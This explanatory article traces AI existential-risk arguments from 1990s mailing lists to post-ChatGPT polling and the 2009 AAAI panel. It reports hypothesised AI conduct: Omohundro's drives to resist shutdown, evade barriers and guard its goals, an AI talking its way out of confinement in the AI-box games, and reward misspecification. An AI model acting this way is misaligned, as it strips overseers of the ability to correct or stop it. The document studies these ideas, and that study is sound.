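# AI existential risk before and after ChatGPT: the early online writing, its dismissal, and the change in public and professional concern

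## What the dispute is about, and how interest in it can be measured

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or will permanently and drastically reduce what humanity can become. In the late 1990s a small number of people began to argue on internet mailing lists that this danger was real, and most AI researchers who heard the argument dismissed it. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same worry reached newspapers, opinion polls, leading scientists and governments. People still disagree about how much of that change ChatGPT caused and whether those who dismissed the argument early on had good reasons.

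### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He counted a world war fought with conventional weapons as an endurable risk, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. By the same standard, lost jobs and faked videos are not existential risks, but people who tell pollsters that AI worries them may well be thinking of these.

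Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is not completely clear what "existential catastrophe" means, and that the loss can be defined as a loss of potential or of expected value. Suppose an AI took control of the world and left humanity a one-in-a-thousand chance of regaining it. Humanity's potential would be intact on one reading, because the best possible future could still happen, but nearly all of the expected value would be lost. Most of the public argument concerns extinction or a permanent loss of control, which usually count as existential catastrophes under both definitions.

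A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The early online writers used the term "Friendly AI" for an advanced AI whose goals are compatible with human interests, but "alignment" has since largely replaced that term.

The worry is that developers may build a superintelligence before they know how to align it, and that it could outmanoeuvre the people who tried to correct or stop it. Some people who hold this view also expect an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI improves AI and capability rises very fast. That would leave little time to notice a mistake.

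### A short chronology

The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. Later in the 1990s the discussion moved onto mailing lists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a great deal on them, founded the non-profit Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's official mission until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and afterwards it aimed to reduce the risk from unfriendly ones. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there led to LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009 and became the main online forum for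 the argument.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year in which Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also drew wide attention to the subject. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the "mainstreaming" of AI safety from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. It also describes an "explosion of AI in the public consciousness" after ChatGPT's release, but this refers to AI in general and only partly to its dangers.

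In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published another, a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. By October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). By then, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models were also calling for a slowdown, but President Trump resisted one because he feared it would give China an advantage.

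### Attention, awareness, concern and priority

A claim that interest in AI risk has grown can mean at least four things. This table gives invented examples of survey questions that could measure each one.

| Measure | Meaning | Invented survey question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much the media cover the subject | "In the past week, how many news stories about AI did you see or hear?" |
| Awareness | Whether people think of it without a prompt | "Which dangers to humanity's survival come to your mind first?" |
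| Concern | Whether it worries them | "How worried are you that AI could escape human control?" |
| Priority | Whether they rank it above other issues | "Which one of these ten issues should the government deal with first?" |

Researchers usually measure attention by counting articles, which is more reliable than people's memory of the news. The other three have to be measured with surveys, and they do not rise and fall together.

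Between 2024 and 2026, Americans' awareness of AI as an extinction risk more than doubled on one measure, while concern about AI in daily life stayed flat on another. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works to make the risk better known, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. It counts people as aware if they list AI, robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a further survey in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years.

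Neither series is ideal. The Observatory surveys only 300 people at a time, recruited through a website for paid research volunteers, and it cautions in its write-up against reading much into the 34% alone. With samples that small, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% is probably too large for that. The first survey also came just after ChatGPT's release, so the series has no figure from before it. Pew's samples are far better, but its question covers everything from homework to medical diagnosis, and a person can come to believe that AI might end the world without feeling any worse about the AI on their phone.

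Poll results also depend on whether the question mentions AI. About eight in ten adults in the poll that the Los Angeles Times carried said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is far more than the third who think of AI unprompted when asked about extinction, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing.

Survey results look most contradictory on how much priority people give AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of US adults are very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. In the same season, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) ranks AI eleventh among 16 election issues, with 44% of registered voters calling it very important to their vote, against 84% for the economy. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans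 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, no more than 1% in any month from January to July gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's published results have no separate category for AI.

Pew's 44% and Gallup's 1% are both fair descriptions of AI's priority in one country in one year. Most of the gap probably comes from how the question is asked, since Pew lets a voter call all 16 issues very important and Gallup asks for the top one. There is a similar gap for climate, with 41% of voters in Pew's poll calling environment and climate policy very important, while Gallup's figure for the environment never rose above 1% in those seven months.

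A deeper problem with the open question is that people can stop naming an issue without changing their view of it. Christopher Wlezien (2003) set this out formally in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. In his account, an issue's importance is the weight, *b*, that a person gives it when judging politicians. How much of a problem it is depends on the distance between what the person wants, *S*, and what policy delivers, *Q*. The person names the issue with the largest product *b* × |*S* − *Q*|. Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 0.2 and sees a distance of 6, and gives the economy a weight of 0.3 and sees a distance of 3. AI scores 1.2 and the economy 0.9, so the voter names AI. If a recession then widens the economic distance to 7, the economy scores 2.1 and the voter names it instead, though their view of AI is the same. The political science site Good Authority makes the same point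 about immigration, which a pandemic or an economic crisis can push off voters' minds for a while.

Asking people to name the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found that people's answers still mostly reflect how bad things are in each area, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

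The usual wording of the "most important problem" question draws fewer mentions of future dangers than almost any other wording would. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports a September 2009 experiment in which 906 American adults each answered one of four versions of the question, assigned at random. In the standard version, which asked about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share was 7% when the question was about the world today and 14% when it was about the world in the future. It rose to 25%, more than for any other answer, when the question asked for the most serious future problem "if nothing is done to stop it". Mentions of the economy fell from 49% to 10% across the four versions. AI existential risk is also a global, future and perhaps preventable problem, so a score near zero on Gallup's question is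 weak evidence that Americans would give it no weight. The 25% is no more accurate a measure than the 1%, though, because the last wording steers people towards problems of this kind, and governments also have to spend on present ones.

The same distinctions apply to professionals. An AI researcher may think extinction a real possibility and still spend a whole career on something else.

### Three grounds for dismissal

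People who dismiss the argument have said that its reasoning is wrong, that the people making it lack credibility, or that the danger is too distant to work on now. "That is science fiction" can express any or all of these objections. It can mean that the reasoning is fanciful, that it comes from enthusiasts whom nobody need take seriously, or that the machines are a century away. It helps to distinguish these objections because different evidence bears on each.

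The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to the argument itself. He holds that a superintelligent machine would have no desire to preserve itself unless somebody programmed one in. Steve Omohundro argued the opposite in a 2008 paper, saying that a drive for self-preservation would emerge in any sufficiently advanced AI, roughly because a machine that has been switched off cannot finish its task, whatever the task is. If LeCun is right, he would have been equally right in 1996. Experiments on better AI systems may provide evidence for or against his objection, but progress in AI does not by itself make it obsolete.

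The objection to the source was easy to make in the early years. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the work of 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology. A professor of computer science in 2005 who learned that a small non-profit from those circles planned to build a friendly, self-improving AI might well have stopped reading there. That would have been reasonable, because nobody has time to check every alarming argument, and who makes an argument is some guide to whether it is worth checking. But it is a poor guide to whether the argument is true, and the objection weakens once people with established reputations examine the reasoning themselves and agree. It should weaken much less if they only repeat what they have heard.

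Objections about timing are the ones that advances in technology can undermine. Anyone who ignored the risk only because they expected human-level AI to be many decades away has to reconsider when that forecast shortens. As late as May 2023, some researchers dismissed the risk because they were confident that human-level AI was still far off. That same year Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current systems, said he had cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from between 20 and 50 years to 20 years or less.

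The objection that it is too early to work on AI risk depends on two estimates, how far off dangerous AI is and how long alignment would take to solve, though people usually state only one. If dangerous AI is 50 years off and alignment would take 10 years to solve, there are 40 years to spare, but if alignment would take 60, the work is already late. Some critics add that early work is wasted because nobody can make a system safe before knowing what it will look like. Faster progress in AI does not refute that claim, which has to be tested by checking whether the early work was useful once the systems arrived. An objection that no longer holds may still have been sound given what people knew when they made it.

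ChatGPT was evidence about how fast AI was advancing, so it gave researchers whose objection was about timing a reason to reconsider. It was much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to preserve itself, so a researcher who had shared LeCun's objection and dropped it the winter ChatGPT came out would have needed some other reason.

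## Mailing lists and blogs, 1996 to 2012

Most of the early case for AI existential risk was developed on two mailing lists and two blogs. Anyone who joined could reply to a post within the hour, without an editor's approval. This suited people who wanted to think aloud about a subject that had no established academic field, but it also gave computer scientists an easy reason not to read what they wrote.

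### The venues

The Extropians list opened in 1991 for a strand of transhumanism with strong libertarian leanings. Its members discussed cryonics, nanotechnology, copying minds into computers, and what would follow if machines became smarter than people. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote there, as did Peter Thiel and Julian Assange, years before either was widely known. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early posts private, so the public archive begins in 1996. The list came closest to a scholarly exchange in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay about the singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the list then argued over the results.

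Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, in 2000. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of his scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate calmly, and he meant the list for people already used to discussing superintelligence. Its best-known episode was a test of whether people could keep a dangerous AI harmless by sealing it off from the world. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI in separate typed conversations with two people who were sure that no AI could talk them into releasing it, and both let him out. He refused to publish the transcripts. In three later games, played for money, he won once and lost twice. The games were decent evidence that a confident person can be persuaded, but without the transcripts nobody else could judge whether his methods had much to do with AI.

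Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006 with the backing of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and it reached a wider public. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily until 2009, mostly about probability, cognitive biases, quantum mechanics or ethics. He thought humanity might get only one attempt at building a superintelligence and would therefore have to work out a safe design in advance, a kind of reasoning he thought people were bad at. LessWrong grew out of those posts and let any registered user write posts, comment, and vote other people's contributions up or down.

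A 2012 thread illustrates what online discussion offered in place of peer review. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), then head of the Singularity Institute, posted a timeline of ideas about AI risk up to 1993. Readers corrected his date for the start of the public Extropians archive and supplied passages he had missed by Good and the mathematician John von Neumann. One reader accused him of cherry-picking because he had left out the sceptics, whom the reader considered the vast majority of qualified people. Muehlhauser asked for a critic who had published before 1993. The reader replied, reasonably, that nobody writes refutations of an idea until it becomes popular, and the exchange more or less ended there. A journal referee with the same complaint could have delayed publication until Muehlhauser addressed it.

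Muehlhauser compiled the timeline partly to reduce "unwarranted hero worship", and it shows that little of the argument began with Yudkowsky. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would rule the world, and he wanted people to destroy them all. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, wrote five years later that an off switch might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. Vinge argued in 1993 that a mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would sooner or later talk its way out, which is the idea behind the SL4 games. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short public case for the institute's work by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good.

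### From hastening superintelligence to warning of it

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence to be built as soon as possible. In "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay he first wrote in 1996 at the age of 17, he said he had had enough of a world in which 150,000 people died every day, and he expected smarter minds to stop the deaths. He also assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. On that view, there was little reason to spend time on safety, because millions of people would die during each month of delay.

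By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer believed that intelligence automatically brings good behaviour. On 18 April of that year he told the Extropians, in a post titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), that what he had planned as a small side paper had grown to twice the length of the work it belonged to. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), distinguishes between getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, getting it to learn what is right, and getting it to want to learn. He thought other branches of AI would solve all but the last along the way.

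He still intended the institute to build an AI, a "Transition Guide" that would develop nanotechnology safely and help humanity through to whatever came next. It would potentially have nearly absolute power over the physical world. This alarmed him less than it might have, because he regarded the abuse of power as an evolved human tendency that a machine need not share. He wanted the AI's designers to be able to look back and say, "We won this cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin." In assessing policies, he marked both regulating AI and giving it up with a minus sign.

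Five years later Yudkowsky called smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". He still favored creating it, and wrote in the same passage that humanity would probably either become smarter or become extinct. But he now thought developers had to solve Friendly AI first, and the one outcome he ruled unacceptable was success at AI without it. In a series of autobiographical posts in 2008, he concluded that his younger self, given the means, might have destroyed the world. His change of mind doesn't show whether the argument is right, but it does count against the suspicion that he made up a danger to suit his project, since the danger he described was that projects like his would succeed too soon.

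### The argument

The fullest early statement of the case for AI risk is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter for a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky argues that people associate intelligence with the gap between a professor and a dullard, when they should think of the gap between humans and mice. He adds that intelligence produced the gun, so it is wrong to say that intelligence is no match for one. An AI well beyond the human range could therefore be far more powerful than a clever person with a fast computer.

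Yudkowsky argued that an AI's power to do something is not evidence that it would want to. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He called this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake and found it both in the prediction that an AI able to wipe out humanity would do so and in the prediction that an AI able to cure diseases would cure them. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, so nobody should expect AIs in general to be friendly or hostile.

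Omohundro, a former professor of computer science, supplied a reason why harmless goals might still lead to harm. The abstract by Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, promises to show that intelligent systems need careful design to keep them from behaving harmfully, whatever their goals. He gave the reasoning in a ten-minute talk that March, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, printed the transcript. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess:

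- If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent that.
- Better algorithms would improve its play for ever after, so it has a reason to rewrite itself and to work around barriers meant to stop it.
- A rewrite that altered its goal would be a disaster by its present standards, much as a lover of books would not want to become a burner of books, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
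- More energy, matter and computing power would help with chess as with almost anything else, and a chess goal gives no weight to the people who own them now.

The example relies on a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. An agent avoids every such loss only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Omohundro inferred that a system able to inspect and improve itself would remove its own inconsistencies until it behaved like the rational agent in economics textbooks. He thought it would then protect its goals from change, with a few odd exceptions. For instance, it might give itself a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, to deter an enemy.

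The theorem alone does not support the inference. A LessWrong commenter objected in 2012 that one can describe any behaviour as maximising something, by scoring whatever the system does as 1 and everything else as 0. By that standard, a machine that let people unplug it would also be a perfect maximiser. To predict that a machine will resist being unplugged, one also has to assume that its goal concerns the future of the outside world and that it can plan that far ahead. The chess programs of 2008 had no such goal and did not model the possibility of being unplugged.

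*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, reads Omohundro as making a claim about the kinds of AI that already existed. He had invited that reading by telling his audience that the argument covered every system discussed at the conference, although he also limited it to systems that became "sufficiently powerful". Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a later MIRI paper, found the early arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical" and tried to formalize them. Omohundro recalled angrier objections in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while people at some of his lectures had stood up red in the face and screamed.

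Yudkowsky's chapter explains why he thought it would be hard to avoid these risks by giving an AI a goal that includes human welfare. Developers can choose the wrong goal, which he called philosophical failure, or write code that does not pursue the goal they chose, which he called technical failure. His example of technical failure was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard suggested training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion. While such a machine was weak, it might behave well, because it could make people smile only by pleasing them. Once it was powerful enough, it might satisfy the same training by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

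Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm. Hibbard was right about the terminology. But the problem of smiling faces arises, regardless of the algorithm, when developers test a goal in one setting and rely on it in a very different one, and Hibbard's framework does not rule that out.

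The last step is the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky compared to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists spent weeks stacking uranium and graphite, and very little happened until each fission triggered, on average, slightly more than one further fission. He concluded that slow progress in AI research was weak evidence of how fast an AI would improve once it could do the research itself. He thought it "misguided or downright suicidal" to put off work on Friendly AI until somebody had built an AI, because the preparation would take years and there might be no warning.

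In 2001, Yudkowsky had given a second reason for planning around a sudden jump. In his example, a company forecasting a toll bridge's revenue cautiously assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer cautiously assumes ten times as much. For safety work, the cautious assumption was that an AI would go from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours. He roughly estimated that a traffic-control AI could kill a few million people and a superintelligence several billion, so a 0.1% chance of the second deserved about as much attention as the certainty of the first. This is a respectable way to set a safety margin, but it isn't evidence that the jump will happen. Yudkowsky knew the difference and said separately that he also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, a forecast that needed its own support.

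Yudkowsky's chapter likened early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, a comparison that has aged badly because current AI systems use neural networks. But in the same passage he described a route to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without understanding the combined system. Companies have since developed AI in much this way.

### One runaway AI or a growing economy

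Hanson accepted that machines as capable as people would quickly transform the world, but he doubted that one machine would do it alone. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias for several weeks at the end of 2008, and MIRI published the posts as a book in 2013. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI, starting in one laboratory, might improve itself within days or weeks until nobody else on Earth could compete. Hanson expected growth to be rapid but spread over many firms and machines that traded with one another, with no project ever far ahead.

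A hypothetical example shows the question behind much of the dispute. Suppose an AI's first improvement to itself adds 10 points of ability, and each later improvement is a fixed multiple of the one before.

| Round | Total gain if each gain is half the last | Total gain if each gain is 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

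If the multiple *r* is below 1, the total never exceeds 10 / (1 − *r*), which is 20 when *r* is one half, but above 1 the total has no limit. Yudkowsky therefore argued that self-improvement would either level off or grow explosively, since steady, moderate growth would need a multiple very close to 1. In his 2006 chapter he had contrasted multiples of 0.9994 and 1.0006.

In practice, those two numbers differ less than the reactor example suggests. Starting from the same 10 points, the first gives about 7,500 points after a thousand rounds and the second about 13,700. The multiple also doesn't determine how long those rounds take. A thousand rounds could take an afternoon or a thousand years, depending on whether each improvement requires only thinking or also experiments, new chips and money.

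In terms of this example, Hanson replied that the multiple belongs to the economy as a whole, not to any one member. Suppose each point of improvement in a laboratory leads to another half a point there and 0.7 of a point elsewhere, through customers, suppliers and rivals who borrow the idea. The whole economy then grows without limit, but a laboratory that shuts itself off stalls at 20. Hanson's post "Fund UberTool?" made the point with an imaginary investment pitch from a company that says it has found a set of tools that improve one another, and plans to work in isolation until it can take over much of the world economy. He thought sensible investors would turn it down.

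Hanson also had a real example in Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his own team build better tools. The tools were excellent and the whole computer industry ended up using them, but Engelbart's group never pulled ahead. In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", a reply that Yudkowsky and Hanson reprinted, Yudkowsky argued that a mouse helps an engineer with a small part of the work but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would improve its own ability to invent.

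They disagreed in much the same way about history. Hanson pointed out that growth had accelerated sharply with the spread of humans, then of farming, then of industry. Farming societies took about a thousand years to double their output, while the industrial economy takes about fifteen. Another jump of that size could cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But the gains from industry had spread to many countries through trade and imitation, and he expected the next gains to spread too.

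Yudkowsky looked further back, to human evolution. He argued that evolution had worked on human ancestors at a roughly steady pace and had given humans brains only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet it had produced a species that went to the Moon. He also objected that economists had measured only a world in which the human brain stayed the same, so the patterns they found might not hold once human brains no longer did the thinking. Hanson answered that concepts such as "optimisation" and "recursion", unlike those of economics, had never been tested on well-understood cases.

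Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from the work of Douglas Lenat, who in the early 1980s had written Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb. Eurisko had some striking successes and then stalled. Lenat concluded that machines needed a vast store of everyday knowledge, and he spent the following decades having people enter it by hand into a system called Cyc. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life, and that Eurisko had stalled because each improvement it made to itself led, on average, to less than one further improvement. Hanson replied in a post called "I Heart Cyc" that the knowledge was probably the main thing. If he was right, a clever new design in one laboratory would not be enough, because the system would still have to gather what everyone else knew.

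Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other, and the available evidence could not have settled the question. Hanson relied on a few past accelerations in economic growth and Yudkowsky on the evolution of humans, neither of which involved AI. Their disagreement matters for safety because if one AI ends up with all the power, a single mistake in its goals could kill everyone. If thousands of AIs share power, people may have time to notice and correct mistakes, though they could still gradually lose control to an economy that no longer depends on them. Hanson also warned, in a post on "total tech wars", that people who believe the first superintelligence will take everything have a strong reason to race to build it.

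### Why outsiders stayed away

*Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001, uses terms such as "subgoal stomps", "wisdom tournaments" and "shaper/anchor semantics", and has a glossary of some 46 pages. It recommends two science fiction novels for a concrete picture of life after the singularity, and discusses whether a superintelligence might serve as the operating system for all the matter in human space. A later head of the institute complained that it used its own terms where standard ones existed and cited hardly any of the relevant work in AI, philosophy or psychology.

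The institute published most of this itself, and some of it was very informal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) told readers the text would stay current until late June, "when I plan to have an unexpected insight", then added that the insight had taken two days. Readers on SL4 would have enjoyed the joke, but it might have put off a professor deciding whether to assign the paper to students. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could discern, there were "no existing major works to cite" on catastrophic risk from AI. He did cite Good and Vinge, but a search like the one Muehlhauser did six years later would have found several others who had made parts of the argument. Yudkowsky had no degree, and many of the people around him had signed up for cryonics or hoped to live for centuries. Such things affect how much time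 a busy person will spend on the question of whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, though they have no bearing on the answer.

One episode did more than any other to give LessWrong a reputation as a strange place, though it had little to do with the main argument about AI risk. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might have a reason to punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it, because expecting punishment would have made them help. The reasoning relied on unusual ideas about decision theory that were popular on the site, and it implied that just reading the post put a person at risk. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for years. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a look.

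The ban made Roko's argument famous. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* ran an article whose headline called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought the argument worked, and that he had been angry because Roko had published something Roko himself believed could hurt readers. By then the story had led many people to think that those who worried about AI were afraid of a vengeful machine god. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had argued that a machine could be dangerous merely by being indifferent to people.

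The writers defended the way they worked. Near the end of his chapter, Yudkowsky said that AI researchers had broken so many promises that it took courage for one of them even to mention human-level AI. Few who did would go on to discuss machines beyond the human level, let alone how to make them safe. A professional association of AI researchers did not convene a panel on such questions until 2009. The relevant knowledge was also scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, psychology and AI, and no university taught the combination. Yudkowsky did not want a great deal of money for the subject yet. He predicted that if the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to mention Friendly AI and produce "anti-science". He preferred long grants for a few young people who had become interested on their own.

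The explanation about taboo is believable and the one about money makes some sense, but neither explains why the work that did exist went largely unpublished. From 2005 to 2007 Yudkowsky and colleagues worked on technical problems and published almost none of the results, partly because they feared helping others to build an AI sooner. That may have been prudent, but it meant outsiders had to take the quality of the work on trust. Omohundro had shown that formal publication was possible, although at a conference for enthusiasts of human-level AI. By March 2012 the institute was coming round to formal publication, and it had more peer-reviewed papers due that year than it had published in the previous eleven years.

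### How far LessWrong's users agreed

LessWrong's users disagreed about which catastrophe was most likely, although from outside they could look like a group of followers with a single opinion. In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander surveyed nearly 1,200 of them and asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. About 23% picked an engineered pandemic. Unfriendly AI came third with about 14%, just behind environmental collapse and barely ahead of nuclear war.

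The respondents were volunteers, mostly young men and many of them programmers. People who found the site too odd had presumably left, which if anything should have raised the figure for AI. The question also made respondents choose a single risk. Somebody who gave engineered pandemics an 11% chance and AI a 10% chance would be counted under pandemics, though most AI researchers of the time would have thought either number wildly high. The survey therefore shows only that six in seven users did not rank AI first, not that they thought the danger small. Users were also willing to hear the institute criticised. A long attack on it by the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, posted in May 2012, became one of the most upvoted pieces on the site.

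## How AI researchers answered, 2009 to 2016

AI researchers first responded collectively to the argument in 2009, when a panel of their main professional society doubted that people would lose control of AI on any large scale and wanted the public to know it. Six years later, both chairs of that panel signed an open letter calling for research on how to make advanced AI do what people want. A book and a conference helped bring this about, but the biggest reason was probably that AI had begun to work much better.

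### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's website lists 25 members, nearly all of them well-known AI researchers. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a self-driving car. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who would later argue publicly against worrying about superintelligence, were also members. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

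Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms, and the AAAI organisers liked the association. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in their interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, cautioned against taking the comparison far. The biologists had halted some experiments and urgently needed to decide what to allow, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

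The panel worked in three subgroups. One looked at near-term problems such as privacy, how machines and people hand control to each other, and the use of AI by criminals or hostile governments. Another studied law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system does harm. Many of these concerns are still relevant. The New York Times (2009) reported in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* that the researchers asked what a criminal could do with software that passed for a human voice.

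The remaining subgroup, on "pace, concerns, control", considered whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". Horvitz and Selman did not include that rationale in the report. They traced the fear of losing control to popular novels and films and named nobody who had argued for it, although Omohundro had presented his paper on AI drives a year before the meeting. It is unclear from the report whether the panel had found a flaw in his reasoning or had never discussed it.

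Horvitz and Selman asked for more research. The panel wanted better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. But if nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its likelihood, the public reassurance that one was unlikely was premature.

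Part of the problem was that people associated the idea with enthusiasts for the singularity. Horvitz told The New York Times that he had felt the society would have to make a statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati", and he compared their hopes to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. The comparison was fair to some of these enthusiasts, but it had little to do with whether a capable machine would resist being switched off.

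A LessWrong reader wrote to David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, to ask whether anyone had shared the panel's rationale yet. McAllester replied that many panellists had supported the wording, but that he himself would not dismiss an "AI chain reaction" within the next few decades and was trying as hard as he could to bring one about.

McAllester had told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow much the same in July 2009. In *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow reported that McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. Later, a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same again. ChatGPT fits the first milestone fairly well. Fortnow thought the second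 would never come, because he believed people reason in ways no machine can. One reader compared him to the chemists who had once believed nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory.

The final report had still not appeared when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim report in a book about the singularity. In a comment printed with it, the AI researcher Itamar Arel attributed the panel's attitude to frustration that a long-awaited breakthrough had not come. He thought the breakthrough might come fairly soon, and warned that dismissing the dangers could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The lines of research he considered promising included a small one called deep machine learning.

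### What changed in five years

In the slides for his January 2015 talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had favoured careful study but seen no great urgency. Panellists had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

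Selman gave machine perception as the main reason. For about fifty years, researchers had written programs that could plan, search and reason. They assumed that some other system would tell the program what was in front of it, but for the most part no system could. Selman said that even Thrun's 2005 car had driven around "blind". Once computers could recognise objects and speech, the older techniques had information to work with, and he expected that combining them would transform the field.

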